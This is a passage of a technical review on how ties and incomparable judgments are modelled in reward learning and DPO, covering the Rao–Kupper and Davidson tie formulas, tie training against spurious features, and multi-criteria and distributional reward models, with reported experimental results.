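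### Choosing which ties to train on

To find which ties affect a model most, Moya and colleagues estimate in *Selective Tie Learning* how much a small amount of training on each tie would change the model's reliance on spurious features. The estimate is the product of two factors. The first is the size of the update the tie produces, which depends on the tie's current margin. The second is how much that update reduces the reliance after the rest of the model adjusts to it. This factor can be negative, so training on some ties increases the reliance.

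When the total weight is small, the effects of different ties add up, so the best set of a given size is the ties with the largest predicted reductions. In a linear model, the predictions were off by about 4% and had the correct direction for 99.8% of ties.

The second factor takes a lot of compute to calculate and requires some measure of spurious reliance. The paper therefore proposes a less demanding rule, which is to train a model on the strict pairs and then choose the ties to which it gives the largest margins, in either direction. If the spurious differences among ties follow a particular Gaussian distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, which grows with the size of the margin $m$.

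Choosing ties by margin beat random selection in the adversarial tests. In a version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen by margin gave 92.1% accuracy, against 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. A second task used real pairs of safe and unsafe responses, into which the researchers inserted emojis so that the safe response usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy on this task was 68.4% with ties chosen by margin and 59.3% with random selection. The second task is closer to real preference data, but its spurious feature, emoji count, is still artificial.

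These experiments created each tie by editing the spurious features of a winning response, so the two versions were about equally good. Selecting pairs with large margins could do harm when annotators declare the ties instead, because a large margin may mean either that the model is relying on a spurious feature or that the annotators overlooked a real difference in quality. Training on the second kind of pair would erase a distinction that the model had learned correctly.

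### Inverting the label instead of balancing it

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, use tied pairs differently, to help a language model recall facts it learned from documents. They label a reference answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. Often the model's answer is also factually correct and differs only in style, so standard DPO trains the model to avoid correct answers because of their phrasing.

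The method uses an AI judge to find these style-only pairs and reverses their labels, so that the model's own answer wins. If a share $p$ of the pairs contains a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$. For example, with two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is 2/3. The two factual pairs push towards the reference style with a total weight of 2, and the three reversed pairs push away from it with a total weight of 3 × 2/3 = 2. These pushes cancel, leaving the push from the factual differences.

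On QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that the model had to answer from memory, the new method raised accuracy from 56.2% to 59.2% at its best checkpoint, while standard DPO reached at most 56.5%. Over three runs the new method averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The effect was much clearer on AToKE, a benchmark about facts that change over time, where 85% of the pairs differed only in style. The new method raised accuracy there from 88.5% to 98.2%, while standard DPO lowered it to 73.8%.

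These comparisons show that large numbers of mislabeled ties can do serious damage, and that reversing their labels can repair it. They don't establish that reversed labels work better than balanced ones. At the start of training, when all margins are zero, balanced ties exert no average push, so the model still learns to prefer the reference style in its first steps. Reversed labels cancel that push immediately, but only if the difference in style is roughly the same in every pair, as the paper assumes. They also continue to favor the other style after the weight on style reaches zero, whereas balanced labels pull the weight towards zero and then stop. Yamamoto and Kawahara prove the cancellation only for the start of training, and they keep training short enough to stay near that point.

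### Half labels and neutral pairs in reward models

Adding ties to reduce spurious learning predates tie training. Moya and colleagues cite robust reward modeling (RRM), a 2025 method that adds "neutral" pairs to a reward model's training data and gives them soft labels instead of random winners. RRM doesn't require the developer to name the spurious features. The neutral tie loss in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* has a similar purpose. Because half labels and random labels have the same average loss, the argument about curvature applies to these methods too. *Selective Tie Learning* notes that RRM keeps many extra pairs even after filtering, so training takes more compute.

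In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue more generally for half labels. They treat a label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first response, so "equally good" means 0.5. If the labels are right on average, finer labels lead to the same best-fitting model as binary ones but contain less noise. They prove that this lowers Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

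To test this, the researchers simulated labels with a strong reward model and trained two smaller reward models on those labels, one based on Llama 3.2 1B and the other on Gemma 2 2B. Adding a middle option to binary labels raised accuracy on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models, from 76.7% to 80.2% for Llama and from 82.4% to 85.8% for Gemma.

They then varied the share of ties in a training set of fixed size, so ties replaced strict pairs instead of adding to them.

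| Share of ties | Llama, similar data | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, similar data | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Including some ties in training slightly improved accuracy on data similar to the training set, but results on RewardBench were mixed. Ties also brought the models' predicted probabilities much closer to those of the labeling model, which suggests that training on strict pairs alone made them overconfident. Training on ties alone failed because a model can fit them all perfectly by giving every response the same score. Strict pairs are still needed to teach the model which features are good.

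This experiment used a more realistic dataset than the hotel task, but it didn't vary any spurious feature. The gains could come from less noisy labels and smaller margins, without the mechanism that Moya and colleagues describe. The experiment does show that a reward model can learn from data with a large proportion of ties and still rank ordinary pairs well.

### Whether the tied responses match on quality

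Tie training helps only if the tied responses have nearly the same causal features. Developers who know which feature is spurious can try to ensure this by editing that feature directly, for example by padding an answer without adding content. If they only suspect which features are spurious, they can vary several, such as length, tone and formatting, while preserving the content. Moya and colleagues also suggest tie-like pairs built from different prompts, which could vary many features at once, but they leave open how to construct ties automatically.

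Ties declared by judges are easier to collect, and the tied answers may differ in spurious features that no developer has thought of. But the judge may be misled. Suppose a judge treats one extra unit of length as worth 0.2 units of helpfulness. This judge will declare a tie when one answer is one unit longer but 0.2 units less helpful than the other, and a model trained on such ties will learn the same trade-off. Tie training can therefore remove reliance on features that the judge ignores, but not a bias that the judge shares. More careful judging helps to the extent that it removes the bias. For example, ties from a judge who checks the facts can reduce the weight the model gives to sounding confident, even if confident answers fooled quicker judges.

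An unbiased judge can also declare a tie between responses that differ greatly in quality on individual criteria. The formula for near-ties shows how much these differences could shrink the causal weight. With 25% ties, a causal difference of τ² = 0.1 reduced the causal weight by 3%. If the tied responses differ as much on causal features as on spurious ones (τ² = 5), the causal weight shrinks to 37.5% of its original size, as the spurious weight does. This calculation assumes that the causal differences vary independently from one tie to the next, but a conflict between criteria links them, because one response gains on safety what it loses on helpfulness.

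The two answers about the wasp nest are a tie of this kind. They differ in helpfulness and safety, which should both affect the score, so the tie penalizes the weights for those criteria. The theorems and most of the experiments don't cover such pairs, because they define or construct ties as responses of equal quality that differ mainly in features that shouldn't count.

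## The case for a separate tie outcome

Tie training uses ties to correct what a model learns from strict pairs, whereas the statisticians who first extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties wanted to predict them. If 90 of 100 judges call two answers equal, two-way labels turn those ties into an even split between people who prefer one answer and people who prefer the other, although at most 10 judges expressed a preference. A model can instead treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability.

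### Two formulas for a tie

Chen and colleagues set out the two standard extensions. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, adds a threshold α to the margin $d = r_A - r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A)=\sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

A tie takes the remaining probability, which works out to

$$P(A \sim B)=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A).$$

The threshold α represents the smallest difference a judge can detect, so response A needs a lead of α to have an even chance of winning outright.

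Davidson's 1970 model puts a third term in the denominator:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}, \qquad P(A \sim B)=\frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+2\nu\sqrt{e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}}.$$

Davidson wanted the odds of a win against a loss to equal $e^d$, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model but not in Rao and Kupper's. He also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which makes ties most common between equals and rarer as the margin grows. The parameter ν sets how common ties are overall.

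With α = log 3 and ν = 1, the values that Chen and colleagues chose, two equal responses tie half the time in both models. At a margin of 1, the models give these probabilities:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Odds of A winning against B winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.1% | 0% | 26.9% | 2.72 |
| Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 4.35 |
| Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 2.72 |

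The two extensions differ more at larger margins. At a margin of 3, the chance of a tie is 11% under Rao–Kupper and 30% under Davidson.

The last column shows the effect of discarding ties. If judges follow Davidson's model, the remaining comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model with the correct margin, so discarding ties wastes data but doesn't distort the scores. If they follow Rao and Kupper's, the odds in the remaining comparisons are 4.35, which implies a margin of 1.47 instead of 1.

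Coin flips have the opposite effect. Under Rao–Kupper, A wins outright 47.5% of the time and also gets half of the ties, for a total of 68.3%, which implies a margin of only 0.77. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the general formula for the learned margin $\hat d$, with $\theta=e^{\alpha}$:

$$\hat d = d+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

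The second term always has the opposite sign to $d$, and its size never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.51 for θ = 3. Coin flips therefore shrink margins without reversing any of them. Small margins shrink proportionally more than large ones. At θ = 3, very small margins lose about 25% of their size, while a margin of 5 loses about 10%. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, every margin shrinks by half, which a developer could undo by rescaling the scores.

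### Agreement and division

Suppose 100 judges compare the two "Canberra" answers, and 90 call them equal while the other 10 split evenly. Another 100 judges compare two answers about the wasp nest, and 50 strongly prefer each. Half labels give both pairs a target of 0.5. A separate tie outcome distinguishes them, and Davidson's formula fits the first pair with ν = 9 and the second with ν = 0.

But the best margin is zero for both pairs, so they differ only in ν. With a single ν for all pairs, the best fit to these 200 judgments is ν = 0.82, which predicts a 45% chance of a tie for each pair. The separate outcome preserves the distinction in the data, but a reward model can reproduce it only by also predicting how likely judges are to call a particular pair a tie. The reward models and DPO variants described below don't do this, since each training run used one value of ν for every pair.

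### A tie as two opposite wins

Taking logarithms of the tie formulas shows how close they are to opposite labels. For Rao–Kupper,

$$\log P(A \sim B)=\log P(A \succ B)+\log P(B \succ A)+\text{constant},$$

and for Davidson,

$$\log P(A \sim B)=\tfrac12\log P(A \succ B)+\tfrac12\log P(B \succ A)+\text{constant}.$$

When α or ν is fixed, the constant has no effect on training. A Rao–Kupper tie is then exactly equivalent to two-way labels at full weight, and a Davidson tie to two-way labels at half weight, provided the labels use the same model's formula for a win. Training with these ties differs from ordinary two-way training only in that formula.

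The pull of a tie towards a zero margin is $\sinh d/(\cosh d+\cosh\alpha)$ for Rao–Kupper and $\tfrac12\sinh\tfrac d2/(\cosh\tfrac d2+\nu)$ for Davidson. The table compares these with the Bradley–Terry pulls.

| Margin | Two-way labels, full weight | Rao–Kupper, α = 0.5 | Rao–Kupper, α = log 3 | Half label | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.440 | 0.366 | 0.231 | 0.122 |
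| 2 | 0.762 | 0.742 | 0.668 | 0.381 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.942 | 0.482 | 0.381 |

A Rao–Kupper tie pulls almost as hard as two-way labels when α is small or the margin is large. At α = 0.5, the two pulls differ by at most about 6%. Davidson's pull likewise approaches that of the half label as ν falls to zero or the margin grows.

Davidson's model with ν = 1 is a special case, because its denominator is a perfect square. The loss for a win becomes $-2\log\sigma(d/2)$, and the loss for a tie, apart from a constant, becomes

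$$-\log\sigma(d/2)-\log\sigma(-d/2).$$

These are the ordinary Bradley–Terry losses for a strict pair and a half label, with the margin halved and the loss doubled. In DPO, the margin is proportional to the constant β, so this is the same as training with half labels and half the β. Experiments that set ν to 1 therefore also test half labels.

### Translation and summarization

Chen and colleagues ran such experiments in 2024, on language models that are old and small by current standards. They compared ordinary DPO with two variants, DPO-RK and DPO-D, which use the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas.

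For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a human reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a strict pair. The two distinct translations with the closest scores formed a "tied" pair, so ties made up half of the combined training set.

For summarization, they used existing human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model on all the comparisons with DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each post as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data.

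Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered the best results. In Chinese–English translation, the best BLEURT score fell from 67.1 to 66.6, excluding one model that scored higher by producing translations three times too long. In French–English translation, the best score barely changed, from 76.5 to 76.4. In summarization, the best win rate against human-written summaries fell from 71.5% to 69.5%.

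DPO-RK and DPO-D avoided most of this loss. In Chinese–English translation, both matched 67.1, the best score from training on strict pairs alone, and stayed much closer to the original model. At that score, the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model's output probabilities, was about 12 for DPO-RK and about 30 for ordinary DPO on strict pairs.

Since DPO-D used ν = 1, its results can be read as those of half labels at half the stated β. The following table compares the summarization win rates on that basis.

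| β | Strict pairs only | Ties entered with one winner | Ties as half labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 67.9% | 63.7% | 64.8% |
| 0.05 | 70.3% | 63.3% | 71.5% |
| 0.10 | 62.5% | 57.4% | 66.0% |

Each win rate comes from 256 summaries and has a standard error of about three points, so most of the gaps within a row could be due to chance. Still, ties entered with one winner did worst at all three values of β. In Chinese–English translation, at β from 0.2 to 0.5, half labels gave scores of 66.9 to 67.1, ties with one winner 66.4 to 66.6, and strict pairs alone 66.2 to 66.5.

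In the experiments, a model trained only on strict pairs strongly preferred one translation in many held-out tied pairs. Its margins on these pairs averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13.2. Training on ties with one translation labeled the winner reduced the standard deviation to 4.8, and DPO-RK reduced it to 1.3. Under the Rao–Kupper formula for classifying pairs, the strict-only model correctly identified 33% of the ties and DPO-RK identified 72%. However, accuracy on clear preferences fell from 87% with the strict-only model to 75% with DPO-RK.

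### Why ties hurt DPO here but help in tie training

In these experiments, tied pairs lowered the quality of models trained with ordinary DPO but made models trained with a tie outcome more robust. The difference in labeling explains part of this. For ordinary DPO, Chen and colleagues entered each tied pair once, with one response marked as the winner, and never used two-way or half labels. The winner was the response with the slightly higher BLEURT score in translation and the one the human annotator had picked in summarization.

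Those winners seem to have carried little information. When the researchers reversed the winner in every tied summarization pair, the win rate was 60.9%, compared with 58.6% for the original labels, a difference of about six summaries. If the original winners had usually been better, reversing them should have lowered the win rate. The labels therefore behaved more like random choices than like a consistent bias.

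Tie training often assigns labels by coin flip too, so arbitrary labels alone can't explain the clash. They do add noise, because a single label pushes the scores apart even when the margin is zero. The translation runs updated the model after every four pairs, and half of all pairs were ties, so each update included a lot of noise. Replacing the single labels with half labels removes this noise, and the harm disappeared in most of the matched comparisons above.

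The two lines of research also measured different things. The gains from tie training came mainly on tests that reversed a spurious correlation, with almost none on ordinary test pairs. Chen and colleagues chose ties for their similar scores, without controlling how the responses differed, and measured only ordinary quality, so their results wouldn't have shown any gain in robustness. Their experiments are evidence against naming winners in a large number of near-ties, but not against training on ties.

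### TODO

A later paper, *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025), applies the Rao–Kupper formula to DPO and tests it on newer models, with ties determined by a scoring rule or by human voters. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI responses scored by GPT-4. Two responses counted as tied if they had the same weighted score for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they expressed confidence. About 17% of the pairs in the full dataset are ties by this rule. The researchers varied the share of ties from 0% to 30% by replacing strict pairs with ties. For ordinary DPO, they labeled one response in each tie as the winner.

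The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| 10% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| 30% | 65.6% | 67.4% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

TODO was ahead in every row, but its largest lead came when the training data contained no ties. That lead can only come from the changed formula for a win, which gives strict pairs a stronger effect on training, or from chance differences between runs. Adding ties did not consistently improve TODO's results either. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 graded out of ten, the Mistral model's score fell from 6.74 without ties to 6.24 with 30% ties. The Llama model did best with 20% ties, scoring 6.91 compared with 6.74 without any.

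The most relevant result for two-way labels comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and can declare a tie. Ties made up 29% of the votes in one public collection. When 17% of the training data were ties, TODO correctly predicted 78.5% of strict preferences in the test set, compared with 76.3% for ordinary DPO. Without ties in the training data, TODO predicted 76.8% correctly and DPO 77.5%.

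These runs used α = 0.1, where the pull of a Rao–Kupper tie is within 0.3% of that of two-way labels at full weight, and the formula for a win is almost unchanged. The comparison is therefore very close to a test of two-way labels against single labels on ties that people declared themselves. Accuracy was 2.1 points higher with two-way labels, and 1.4 points higher on UltraFeedback with 20% ties. That test set had 1,500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, and the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

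The gain is also unlikely to come from predicting ties well. At α = 0.1, the model can't assign any pair more than a 5% chance of a tie, though 17% of training pairs were tied.

### Reward models with ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu tested the Rao–Kupper formula for reward modeling in 2024. In a simulation with a known reward function, they generated labels from the Rao–Kupper model and trained one network with ties and another with the ties replaced by coin flips. The network trained with ties had more accurate margins, but its average error was only 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

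They also asked two large language models which pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 picked 847 and Qwen2 picked 3,553, so the number of ties depended heavily on the judge. They then trained a smaller model with ordinary DPO and with a version that accounts for ties. The version that accounts for ties tended to do better as the share of tied pairs rose, and it clearly outperformed ordinary DPO when the training set contained only ties.

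That last result arises because training on ties alone leaves the model unchanged. All margins are zero when DPO starts, and a tie produces no gradient at a zero margin. Ordinary DPO learns from the winners that the dataset had assigned to those pairs. The comparison shows that leaving the model unchanged was better than training it on forced choices between similar answers, but it provides little evidence about how well a reward model learns from ties.

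*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to video. It trains a reward model on 64,390 pairs of videos with a Rao–Kupper parameter of θ = 5, which gives two equally good videos a two-thirds chance of tying. The model agreed with human judgments on 72.2% of pairs in a benchmark that included ties, compared with 61.3% for the best earlier model that evaluated finished videos. The source of the gain is unclear because the two models also differed in architecture and training data, and the paper doesn't compare the tie formula with ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

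For many of the pairs, annotators rated both videos from 1 to 3 on how well they matched the prompt, on motion and on visual quality. The researchers added up the ratings, counting prompt match and motion double, and called the pair a tie if the totals differed by one point or less. If two videos have the same visual quality, but one matches the prompt better by one level and the other has better motion by one level, the totals are equal and the pair is a tie. The pair is also a tie if the videos differ only by one level of visual quality, even though one video is better. A separate tie outcome can't recover these differences because the tie label doesn't record them.

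### One more parameter, but still one score

Developers who prefer two-way labels can point out that the tie formulas require changing the loss and choosing α or ν, and that a poor choice can make training fail. Guo and colleagues found that results varied little for α between 0.1 and 0.5, but training on UltraFeedback without ties diverged at 0.8. At 1.2, training diverged on three of their four datasets. Chen and colleagues used a value of about 1.1 without trouble, though with a much larger β, so a value that is safe in one setup may not be safe in another.

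The benefit may also be small if only the ranking matters. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, applied 72 ranking methods to the results of 20 language models on four math competitions. The methods included paired-comparison models and voting rules, and some counted a tie as half a win. Most of the rankings nearly matched a ranking by average accuracy, and on each benchmark between 19 and 34 methods matched it exactly. But each pair of models was compared 2,400 times per benchmark. A reward model's training data may compare a pair of responses only once, so the treatment of a single tie can matter more.

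In the wasp example, A ties with B and B ties with D, but A beats D. The threshold lets the Rao–Kupper model predict all three judgments, which a model that expects tied responses to have equal scores can't do. Suppose A scores 0.8 above B and B scores 0.8 above D, so A scores 1.6 above D. With α = log 3, a tie is the most likely outcome for the first two pairs, and a win for A is the most likely outcome for the third.

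But the scores still lie on a single scale, so margins sum to zero around a loop and neither formula can represent a cycle of strict preferences. A judge who finds two answers equally good also gives the same label as a judge torn between helpfulness and safety. Distinguishing these judges would take a fourth outcome or more than one score.

In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) take the second route for a different purpose, finding the features that distinguish items such as cover letters. A language model compares two items and lists the features on which they differ. Each item has a separate score for each feature, and the language model is most likely to leave out a feature when the two items have equal scores on it. Each feature also has its own parameter for how readily the language model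 mentions it.

In such a record, the two "Canberra" answers would be equal on every feature, while each wasp answer would score higher than the other on one feature. Standard reinforcement learning would still need a single reward, so a developer would have to decide how much each feature counts.

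## The case that a conflict between criteria is not a tie

Some decision theorists and machine learning researchers think it is a mistake to score the two answers about the wasp nest equally, as if they were two ways of saying "Canberra". Calling two responses equal is a verdict, and a judge torn between helpfulness and safety hasn't reached one. Training the model to treat that pair as equal therefore teaches it a preference that nobody expressed.

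### The small-improvement test

Suppose a judge can't choose between response A, the full insecticide instructions, and response C, the advice to call a pest controller. The judge does prefer A+, a slightly improved version of A that adds, for example, a sentence about which mask to wear, to A. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C, so A+ would be better than C. If the judge still can't choose between A+ and C, then A and C were not equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

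B's ties with A and D fail the same test, because A beats D. But the judge may also be missing small differences, as the Rao–Kupper threshold assumes. C may have been slightly better than A, in which case the improvement only closed the gap.

A longer chain can separate the two explanations. Suppose the judge has a threshold of α and prefers A+ to A and A to D. The scores of A+ and D must then differ by more than 2α. If the judge is also undecided between C and A+, and between C and D, both scores must lie within α of C's and so differ by at most 2α. No set of scores can therefore produce all four judgments.

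Real judgments are noisy, so this test would require repeated comparisons. A defender of the single scale could also argue that dissimilar responses are harder to compare, which would make the threshold larger for A against C than for A against D. The Rao–Kupper model rules this out by using the same threshold for every pair, but the position is coherent, and the test can't refute it.

### Preferences with gaps

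Standard utility theory assumes completeness, which means that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equal. Drago and colleagues trace doubts about this axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who used it in their theory of utility. In 1962 Robert Aumann developed utility theory without it. He argued that people who can't choose are not irrational, and that forcing them to choose violates their rationality.

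Efe Ok showed in 2002 how several utility functions can represent such incomplete preferences. The person prefers A to D only if all the functions agree. With one function for helpfulness and another for safety, this rule is Pareto dominance. A weighted sum of the two functions would also put A above D, but it would rank A against C too, which the person had left unranked. A single score can therefore respect all of a judge's preferences, but it must add preferences the judge doesn't have.

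Kfir Eliaz and Ok asked in 2006 how to tell from a person's choices whether the person is indifferent or undecided. Ok and Gerelt Tserenjigmid extended the distinction in 2022 to choices that vary randomly, as preference labels do.

Drago and colleagues also cite behavioral experiments. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict. Dhar found in 1997 that they also do so when the options are similarly attractive, so a refusal to choose isn't enough to tell which of the two caused it. In a 2022 study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who were free to defer made more consistent choices than people who had to pick. If annotators behave the same way, requiring them to pick a winner makes preference data less consistent.

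### Reinforcement learning with a fourth answer

Drago and colleagues build these ideas into a method they call comparison-based reinforcement learning. A judge sees two trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. The method uses these answers to learn a reward with one dimension for each criterion. The developer has to know how many criteria there are.

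Let $\delta_i$ be the first option's lead on criterion $i$, and $\bar\delta$ the average lead. Each answer gets a strength $h$:

$$h_\succ=\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad h_\prec=-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad h_\approx=a,\qquad h_\parallel=\gamma\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}+b.$$

The probability of an answer is its $e^h$ divided by the sum of $e^h$ over all four answers. The constants $a$ and $b$ set how readily the judge answers "equal" and "incomparable". The square root measures how unevenly the leads are spread across the criteria, and γ sets how strongly the judge reacts to that unevenness. This is the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model. With a single criterion and no "incomparable" answer, it reduces to Davidson's model.

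The next table applies the formula to the scores in the wasp example, with $a=1$, $b=0$ and $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the values that Drago and colleagues used for a simulated judge.

| Pair | Lead in helpfulness, safety | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two "Canberra" answers | 0, 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| A against D | +1, +1 | 39.9% | 5.4% | 39.9% | 14.7% |
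| A against C | +4, −2 | 19.2% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 59.0% |

A's net lead across the two criteria is 2 against both D and C. A Bradley–Terry model that scored responses by adding the two criteria would therefore give A an 88% chance of being preferred to either one. The model with four answers distinguishes the two pairs because only one of them involves a conflict between the criteria.

A weakness of the spread term is that it reacts to uneven leads even when they don't conflict. A response that leads by 10 on one criterion and ties on the other dominates its rival, but its spread is 7.1, while the strength of "first better" is only 5. With two criteria, γ must therefore be below 0.71 to ensure that a dominating response is always more likely to win than to count as incomparable. With four or more criteria, no value of γ meets both this condition and the model's other requirements.

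### Why the loss has more than one valley

Those other requirements concern extreme cases. The most likely answer must be that one option is better if it is far better on every criterion, "equal" if the options are equal on every criterion, and "incomparable" if one option is far better on some criteria and equally far behind on the rest.

Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more criteria, no model that meets these requirements has a convex loss for all four answers. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so any low point that training finds is the lowest one. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, is convex in the margin.

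The loss for the label "incomparable" is not convex. With the constants above, it is 0.25 when the first response leads by 4 in helpfulness and trails by 4 in safety, and also 0.25 when the leads are reversed. Halfway between these points, where the responses are equal on both criteria, the loss is 1.74. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. There are two separate regions of low loss because the label doesn't record which response is better on which criterion.

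The general proof assumes a convex loss for every answer and follows the probabilities along the line of leads $(x,-x)$:

1. At both ends of the line, "incomparable" must be the most likely of four answers, so its probability there is above ¼ and its loss approaches a finite value. A convex function that levels off in both directions is constant. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore the same along the whole line.
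2. In the middle, "equal" must be more likely than "incomparable", so the constant probability of "incomparable" is below ½. Towards the ends, "equal" must become less likely, so its loss rises. A convex loss that has started to rise keeps rising without limit, so the probability of "equal" falls to zero at both ends.
3. The two strict preferences then share more than half of the probability at the ends. Neither can be as likely as "incomparable", so neither can fall to zero. Their losses level off too, which makes their probabilities constant.
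4. With three constant probabilities, the fourth is constant as well. "Equal" has probability zero at the ends, so it has probability zero in the middle, where it was supposed to be the most likely answer.

### What the theory guarantees

If training finds the best fit, the theory bounds the gap between the learned and true answer probabilities, and the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. If training stops at another local minimum, the bound has an extra term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. Drago and colleagues describe a procedure that finds the best fit for two criteria, but finding it for three remains an open problem. Reward models built on neural networks have many local minima anyway, so losing convexity matters less for them than for the linear models in these theorems.

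A harder problem is that different rewards can produce identical answers. The data determine the sum of the criteria. With two criteria, they leave open which is which and how large their conflict is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the data equally well, and a learned "safety" dimension may contain some helpfulness. The behavior that is best for the sum can always be recovered, but the other guarantees weaken at three criteria and become vacuous beyond that. Asking judges about each criterion separately would remove this ambiguity but require more questions.

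The researchers tried the method only on a grid of 25 cells, where an agent had to reach a target, reach the top row and, in one version, avoid obstacles. A simulated judge that followed their own formula labeled 5,000 pairs of trajectories. With two goals, the method recovered both rewards closely. With three, part of the obstacle penalty showed up in the other two rewards, as the theory predicts. The researchers did not test the method on language models or with human judges. People might also answer "incomparable" because a question confuses them, but the model treats that answer as the result of a conflict.

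### A spread of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the usual two-way choice and changes what the reward model predicts. Each response gets a range of possible scores, meant to cover the different judges or criteria that might apply. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds one from B's:

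$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads the probability over ten evenly spaced scores.

A reward model can't learn the spread from a single pair labeled both ways, because when the means are equal, the formula gives 50% for any values of $s$. It has to learn the spread from other comparisons, in a statistical version of the small-improvement test. Suppose two responses have equal means and standard deviations of 0.5. Raising one mean by 0.5 increases that response's chance of winning from 50% to 76%. If the other response has a standard deviation of 3 instead, the same improvement increases it only to 57%. When improving one response barely changes the result, that is evidence that the other response is disputed.

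To test this, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without indicating which criterion applied to each pair. At first, the prompts gave clues to the criterion, because most of those in the harmlessness data were designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, which made the conflict sharper than in the original dataset.

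They then tested the models, based on Llama 2 7B, on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. The "cautious" rows show the results when each response is ranked by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
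|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version with ten scores ranked the harmful response higher in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary model trained on the same data, but it was 2 points less accurate on helpfulness. The cautious version with a normal distribution ranked the harmful response higher in only 9 fewer pairs than the ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when responses were ranked by their mean scores. The gain therefore came from combining the spread with a rule that penalizes it.

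The models' score distributions also showed that the data mixed two criteria. In the models that used normal distributions, differences between the responses' means accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on helpfulness alone and 77% after training on harmlessness alone, but only 53% after training on both.

The spread shows that people or criteria differ on a response, but not what they differ about. A judge applies the same criterion to both responses in a pair, but the model draws their scores independently. The model could learn that A and C are both disputed without learning that A is more helpful and C is safer.

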